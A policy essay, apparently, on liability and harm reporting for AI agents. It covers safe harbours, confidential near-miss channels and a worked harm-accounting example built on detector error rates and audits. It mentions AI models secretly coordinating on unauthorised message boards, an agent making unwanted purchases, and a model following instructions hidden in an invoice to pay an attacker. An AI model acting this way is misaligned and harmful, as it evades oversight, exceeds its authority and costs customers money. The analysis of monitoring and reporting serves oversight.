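*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Trump administration was embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. But at a meeting on 12 November, officials from the White House's AI task force advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents. The officials argued that existing standards for regulatory action might be outdated and have a "chilling effect" on information sharing, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026).

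It wasn't clear who would benefit from the legal reassurance discussed at the AI task force's meeting. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), described reassurance for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, and treated reporting standards for AI developers as a separate topic. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) noted that the meeting produced no new rule or legal protection.

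A White House memo of 7 December turned the advice into an instruction, telling agencies to "immediately review" their policies on cybersecurity incidents and take lawful steps to encourage voluntary sharing (Geller, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, 2026). Agencies have 12 months to do this. The memo covers incidents that companies have no legal duty to disclose, and companies remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report (Stan, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, 2026). It is also a stopgap in case Congress doesn't renew a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats (The News International, *White House sends urgent message to private sector*, 2026). That law was due to expire on 11 December.

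The model supports giving companies relief from fines when they report harm, because most will keep quiet if they have no duty to report and face a fine when they do. GovAI has recommended trying safe harbours for the same reason. During a rise in AI-assisted attacks, an early warning may well be worth more to other companies than the fine is worth to the government.

But the relief may not protect companies from the consequences they fear most. Federal agencies can't waive lawsuits by customers or states, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in four days after the November meeting. Companies also had little federal liability to begin with. Fischer and Presta say companies generally bear no responsibility when their agents hack someone, because the main federal hacking law requires proof that the attacker intended to gain access.

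Reducing penalties only for companies that report makes reporting cheaper relative to hiding, but reducing them for everyone makes hiding cheaper too. Halving both penalties in the budget example would cut the average cost of hiding from $2 million to $1 million, but the cost of reporting only from $4 million to $3.5 million. Even relief limited to companies that report can be too generous, since a company that expected full forgiveness for reporting would have less reason to prevent the harm. The EPA limits this risk by excluding serious harm and repeat violations, and other agencies could do the same.

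Agencies could pair leniency with a higher chance of discovering harm, and the outside auditors promised under the White House accord might help them find it. But the memo concerns cybersecurity. An agent that buys unwanted headphones with a valid card hasn't breached anyone's systems, so its deployer would gain nothing from the offer of leniency.

### One channel or two

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wants voluntary sharing kept separate from compulsory reporting. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies will share less if doing so could expose them to penalties or trigger a duty to report. The Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing. Its members already share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities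 under an agreement that the information be used only for safety and security.

The argument deserves some suspicion because the members would benefit from keeping their near misses away from regulators, but experience in aviation supports it. Pilots avoided the FAA's reporting programme but later used NASA's, and NASA's independence from the regulator seems to have been a large part of the reason.

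Two reporting channels look better than one, with a compulsory annual return for harm and a confidential channel for near misses that is run by a body that can't impose penalties. A single channel would be simpler, would give the regulator near misses and harms in the same records, and would prevent companies from choosing the more forgiving channel. But it would be less workable under a harm budget than elsewhere. Everything a company reported could affect its account, so its lawyers would review each report before an engineer could send it.

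They would need a firm boundary, because a company might try to report real harm through the confidential channel instead. Aviation's exclusion of accidents suggests that any loss to an outsider should go in the annual return, even if someone has also reported it confidentially. The law could protect the confidential report but not the facts in it, so an auditor who found the same event in the logs could still count it.

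Reports about AI agents would be harder to anonymize than reports from pilots. The US has hundreds of thousands of pilots, and many of them make similar mistakes. Only a handful of companies could have had 1,200 agents communicating on a secret message board, so a useful description would identify the company. The independent body might have to publish general lessons and keep the details of the largest developers' cases private. Anonymizing would work better for deployers, since thousands of companies might run similar shopping agents.

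A confidential channel wouldn't make companies report the harm that counts against their caps. The regulator would still need audits, whistleblowers and a high penalty for concealment. But the channel could bring in warnings that no budget would record, such as the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's models set up before the attack on Hugging Face.

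## A worked harm account for one company's agents

Even a company that wants to report honestly has to work out how much harm its agents caused. A hypothetical company's agents buy goods, pay invoices and manage files for business customers. The agents run 10 million tasks a month, and 2,000 of these cause harm, though the company doesn't know that number. Its automated detector catches 80% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

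### Correcting the detector's count

In a month, the detector flags 1,600 of the 2,000 harmful tasks and 9,998 of the 9,998,000 harmless ones. About 14% of these 11,598 flags are correct. If the company reported every flag as a harm, its total would be almost six times the true number.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). As Edwards, Zivich and colleagues show in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, it follows from adding up the true and false flags. Let *h* be the share of tasks that cause harm, *d* the share of harmful tasks that the detector catches, and *e* the share of harmless tasks that it wrongly flags. The share of all tasks flagged is then:

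*f* = *d* × *h* + *e* × (1 − *h*)

Solving for *h* gives:

*h* = (*f* − *e*) ÷ (*d* − *e*)

In the example, *h* is (0.0011598 − 0.001) ÷ (0.8 − 0.001), or 0.0002. Multiplying by 10 million tasks recovers the 2,000 harms.

The correction works only if the company knows its false-flag rate, *e*, extremely well. The same 11,598 flags give very different answers if the assumed rate changes slightly:

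| Assumed false-flag rate | Estimated harms |
|---|---|
| 0.09% | About 3,250 |
| 0.10% | 2,000 |
| 0.11% | About 750 |
| 0.12% | About −500 |

A negative result means that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. But an estimate of 750 looks reasonable, so a company that chose its own false-flag rate could hide more than 60% of its harm by raising that rate by a hundredth of a percentage point. A mistake about the detection rate matters much less. Assuming 70% instead of 80% would raise the estimate to about 2,290.

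To measure the false-flag rate, people have to check a sample of harmless tasks. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten false flags, and chance variation in that number would give the estimate of harms a 95% margin of error of 7,750 either way. Reducing the margin to 200 would take a sample of about 15 million harmless tasks, more than the company runs in a month.

Small validation samples also make corrected estimates imprecise in medicine. In an HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive. Correcting for test errors lowered this to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mostly because the estimate of the false-positive rate came from only 32 uninfected people.

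*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to AI models that grade other models' answers. It recommends a small pilot to find which kind of error adds more uncertainty, then checking more for that kind. In one example, about 200 human-checked answers give a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That precision is useful for comparing chatbots, but 10 percentage points of this company's tasks is a million tasks.

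Showing that harm has fallen is even harder, because the estimates for both periods contain errors. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correcting for such errors shrank the gap between two experimental conditions from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7.

### Checking the flags by hand

The company can avoid most of this by having people review every flag. They would confirm the 1,600 real harms and discard the rest, so the false-flag rate would no longer matter. The company would then divide 1,600 by the detection rate of 0.8 to get 2,000 harms. At ten minutes a flag, the review would take about 1,930 hours a month, or 12 full-time reviewers.

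It would still have to check that the detection rate was 80%. At that rate, the detector misses 400 harms among nearly 10 million unflagged tasks, or one in 25,000. A random sample of 100,000 unflagged tasks would contain about four. Finding four would be consistent with about 110 to 1,020 missed harms, so the total number of harms could be between roughly 1,700 and 2,600. Reviewing that sample would take more than 16,000 hours.

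Planting 500 fake harms in the records would be cheaper. If the detector caught 400 of them, the range would narrow to about 1,900 to 2,100, as long as real harms are as easy to detect as the fake ones.

Reviewers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused the actions of an AI coding agent. Each tester saw one clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Trained reviewers should do much better, because the testers didn't know what the study was measuring. But reviewers who see six false flags for every real one may also stop checking carefully.

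### Whether the assumed error rates are realistic

Published figures suggest that an 80% detection rate is plausible and a 0.1% false-flag rate is optimistic. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by its coding agent. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. *AgentDoG* reports how well various models identified 250 unsafe agent runs among 500, and its figures imply a false-flag rate for each model. The table applies some of these rates to the hypothetical company:

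| Detector | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Flags a month | Real flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 80% | 0.1% | 11,600 | 14% |
| Anthropic's classifier | 83% | 0.4% | 41,700 | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, a general model | 70% | 0.4% | 41,400 | 3% |
| AgentDoG's most accurate model | 96% | 10% | 1,002,000 | 0.2% |

Qwen's 0.4% rate comes from one false flag in 250 safe runs, so the true rate could easily be above 1%. Anthropic's sample is much larger, but it still leaves a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%. Using 0.3% instead of 0.5% in the correction formula changes the estimate by about 25,000 harms, when the true number is 2,000. Anthropic's rates are per action. If a task involved 20 checked actions with independent errors, about 8% of harmless tasks would receive at least one false flag.

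When Anthropic's classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action. The same error could make it miss an unauthorised purchase like the headphones, so one detection rate may not suit every type of harm.

Laboratory results can look far better than this because the tests contain so many failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), at least 97% of flags were correct, but 87% of the runs had failed. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, who wrote it, calculated that if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, a fairly good detector of their own would raise about 12 false alerts for every true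 one. The hypothetical company's rate of harm is a hundred times lower, and at that rate only about one in 1,200 of the detector's flags would be correct.

Abbasi and colleagues also found that detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on another, although one of these designs was almost perfect when they trained and tested it on the second benchmark alone. A company therefore can't use an error rate measured on different agents. It can't get one from its own dashboard either, because the share of actions that a safety filter blocks isn't an error rate, as *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out. To measure the error rate, somebody independent has to judge a sample of cases.

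Some detectors in commercial use catch far less than 80%. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In one batch of test conversations, its automated checks caught two of the nine recurring problems that human reviewers found. In another, they caught none of 23 defects. An AI judge had often described the problems in its notes, but the developers hadn't connected its scores to the final pass-or-fail result.

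The correction can't help when a detector flags nothing, because the formula then gives an estimate of zero or less. Zhang and colleagues deliberately generated many difficult conversations, so the checks might do better with ordinary customers. Even so, a regulator shouldn't treat a return with no flags as evidence of no harm.

### Ten losses that outweigh the other 1,990

So far every harm has counted equally. Suppose that 1,990 of the 2,000 harms cost customers $50 each and the other ten cost $200,000 each. The small losses add up to $99,500 and the large ones to $2 million. If the company prevented every small loss, its harm count would fall by 99.5%, but its customers' losses would fall by only about 5%.

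An auditor who reviewed a random 5% of tasks would have a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing all ten large losses. In that case, the auditor would multiply the losses in the sample by 20 and estimate a total of about $100,000. If the sample included one large loss, the estimate would be about $4.1 million. Neither estimate is close to the true total of $2.1 million, though the method is correct on average over many months.

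Similarly, if the detector catches 80% of large losses, it has only about an 11% chance of catching all ten in a month.

The auditor can do much better by reviewing a larger share of high-stakes tasks. Suppose 1% of tasks, or 100,000, could move a large sum of money or destroy important data, and all ten large losses come from this group. The auditor reviews the whole group and a random 100,000 of the other tasks. This takes 200,000 reviews instead of 500,000 and finds all ten large losses. The auditor can use the random sample to estimate the small losses to within about $43,000, or 2% of the total.

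A high-stakes group of this size is plausible. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude judged that 0.8% of about a million sampled agent actions appeared irreversible. The company's figure per task would probably be higher, because a task can contain many actions. Anthropic used a similar approach when it searched its own records for break-ins.

The method fails if the company puts a dangerous task in the wrong group. Suppose one of the ten large losses came from a task that looked ordinary. The auditor would have a 99% chance of missing it and understating the total by $200,000. In the other 1% of cases, the auditor would find the loss and multiply it by 99, adding almost $20 million to the estimate.

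*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same weakness in methods for estimating rare failures of language models. A regulator could reduce the risk by defining the high-stakes group itself, based on facts such as payment limits and access to customer data rather than the company's opinion of which tasks are dangerous.

### Putting unlike harms in one unit

Dollars are a good measure of harm from unauthorised payments because the victim has a bill showing the amount lost. They are less suitable for a leaked medical file, where the cost of cancelling cards and changing passwords may be trivial compared with the distress. A dollar figure also doesn't reflect how badly the victim needed the money.

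A regulator could value injuries using a scale from transport policy. The US Department of Transportation values each injury as a fraction of a death, from 0.3% for a minor injury to 10.5% for a serious one and 59.3% for a critical one. If a death is valued at about $13 million, a minor injury counts as roughly $39,000 and a serious one as $1.4 million. The main objection is that 334 minor injuries would then count for more than a death, which many people would reject. A second objection is that economists infer the value of a death largely from the extra pay workers accept for riskier jobs, and poorer workers may accept less.

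A severity score is quicker to assign but harder to add up. To compare ways of approving its agent's actions, Anthropic had a model rate the harm in flagged sessions from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. These scores rank harms but don't show how much worse one is than another. If the hypothetical company scored its $50 losses as 1 and its $200,000 losses as 7, the ten large losses would make up about 3% of the total score, even though they account for 95% of the money lost.

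Separate caps avoid the need for exchange rates between kinds of harm, which is why Nagaraj and Lee would record each kind separately. But somebody has to sort the harms into kinds, and this is error-prone. *AgentDoG* uses ten types, and the best model it tested chose the right one about 59% of the time. More caps also mean more chances of a false alarm. If each of ten caps had an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing a breach, a company that met all ten would have about a 40% chance of appearing to breach at least one.

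A few separate caps seem the best compromise. The regulator could set one for financial loss, measured in dollars, and others for injury and privacy. It would still have to decide how many leaked addresses equal one leaked medical file, but it would not have to weigh privacy harms against injuries.

### Dividing a loss among three parties

Suppose one of the $200,000 losses began when an attacker hid instructions in an invoice. The developer's model followed them and paid the attacker. The deployer had switched off a rule that limited unapproved payments to $20,000.

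One way to assign responsibility is to estimate how much smaller the loss would have been without each party's contribution. There would have been no loss without the attacker, or if the model had ignored the instructions. The loss would have been $20,000 if the payment limit had been on. This test makes the attacker and the developer responsible for $200,000 each and the deployer for $180,000. These amounts add up to $580,000, almost three times the actual loss.

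The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, produces shares that add up to the total loss. It introduces the three contributions one at a time, in all six possible orders, and averages how much each one increases the loss. Switching off the limit adds $180,000 when it comes last, which happens in two of the six orders, and nothing otherwise. The deployer's share is therefore $60,000, and the attacker's and the developer's are $70,000 each.

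The formula depends on estimates of losses that never happened, such as those the agent would have caused with the limit on. It also does not account for blame. The deployer gets the smallest share, though leaving the limit on may have been the easiest way to prevent most of the loss.

The attacker won't file a harm return, so the regulator has to decide how to treat the attacker's $70,000 share. If it drops that share, the two companies' accounts will show only $130,000 of a $200,000 loss. If it divides the share between them in proportion to their own, the developer's total rises to about $108,000 and the deployer's to about $92,000. Including attackers' shares in the budget gives the companies more reason to make such crimes harder, and they are the only parties in the scheme who can do so, though they could fairly complain that the regulator was counting someone else's crime against them.

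A simpler rule would charge the whole loss to the deployer and let it recover some from the developer by contract. Faivre and Cen suggest three questions for choosing whom to tax in the AI supply chain: who should bear the cost, whom the government can feasibly charge, and whether the charge gives that party the right incentives. Charging the deployer is feasible because it controls the payment settings and usually has the logs. The incentives are weaker if a large developer refuses to accept any liability in its contracts, since it would then have little reason to fix the model.

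### Which number to compare with the cap

After all this work, the company still has only an estimate of its harm. The regulator can compare the cap with the central estimate, or with the lower or upper end of the confidence interval. Suppose the cap is 2,000 harms a month and the estimate has a standard error of 200, so that the 95% interval extends about 390 either way. The company's chance of a penalty depends heavily on the rule:

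| True harms | Central estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 2% | Under 1% | 48% |
| 1,800 | 16% | Under 1% | 83% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 2,200 | 84% | 17% | Over 99% |
| 2,400 | 98% | 52% | Over 99% |

Judging compliance by the central estimate splits the risk of error between the company and the public. A company that is actually 10% under the cap has a 16% chance of being wrongly penalized, and one that is 10% over has the same chance of escaping a penalty.

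If the regulator uses the lower bound, the public bears the uncertainty. A company can cause 20% more harm than the cap allows and still avoid a penalty about half the time. Authorities in many countries treat speeding this way, subtracting a few kilometres an hour from a camera's reading before issuing a fine. But a company, unlike a driver, can make the measurement less accurate, and can save money by doing so. If the standard error doubled to 400, the regulator could impose a penalty only when the estimate passed about 2,780, instead of 2,390.

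Using the upper bound makes the company bear the uncertainty, much as the emissions rules do when a plant has missing data. The company then gains from better measurement, but it has to keep its harm well below the official cap. The rule is especially hard on small companies. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks a month, and its auditor samples 1,000 and finds no harm. The true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, or 30 harms a month, while a cap in proportion to the larger company's would allow only two.

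A regulator could combine these rules by using the central estimate for any company whose interval was narrower than, say, ±20%, and the upper bound for the rest. The hypothetical company would just qualify, at about ±19.6%. Small companies could combine several months of samples to reach the same standard. Large companies could not blame a wide interval on a lack of data, and one that measured its harm carelessly would have to stay further below its cap.
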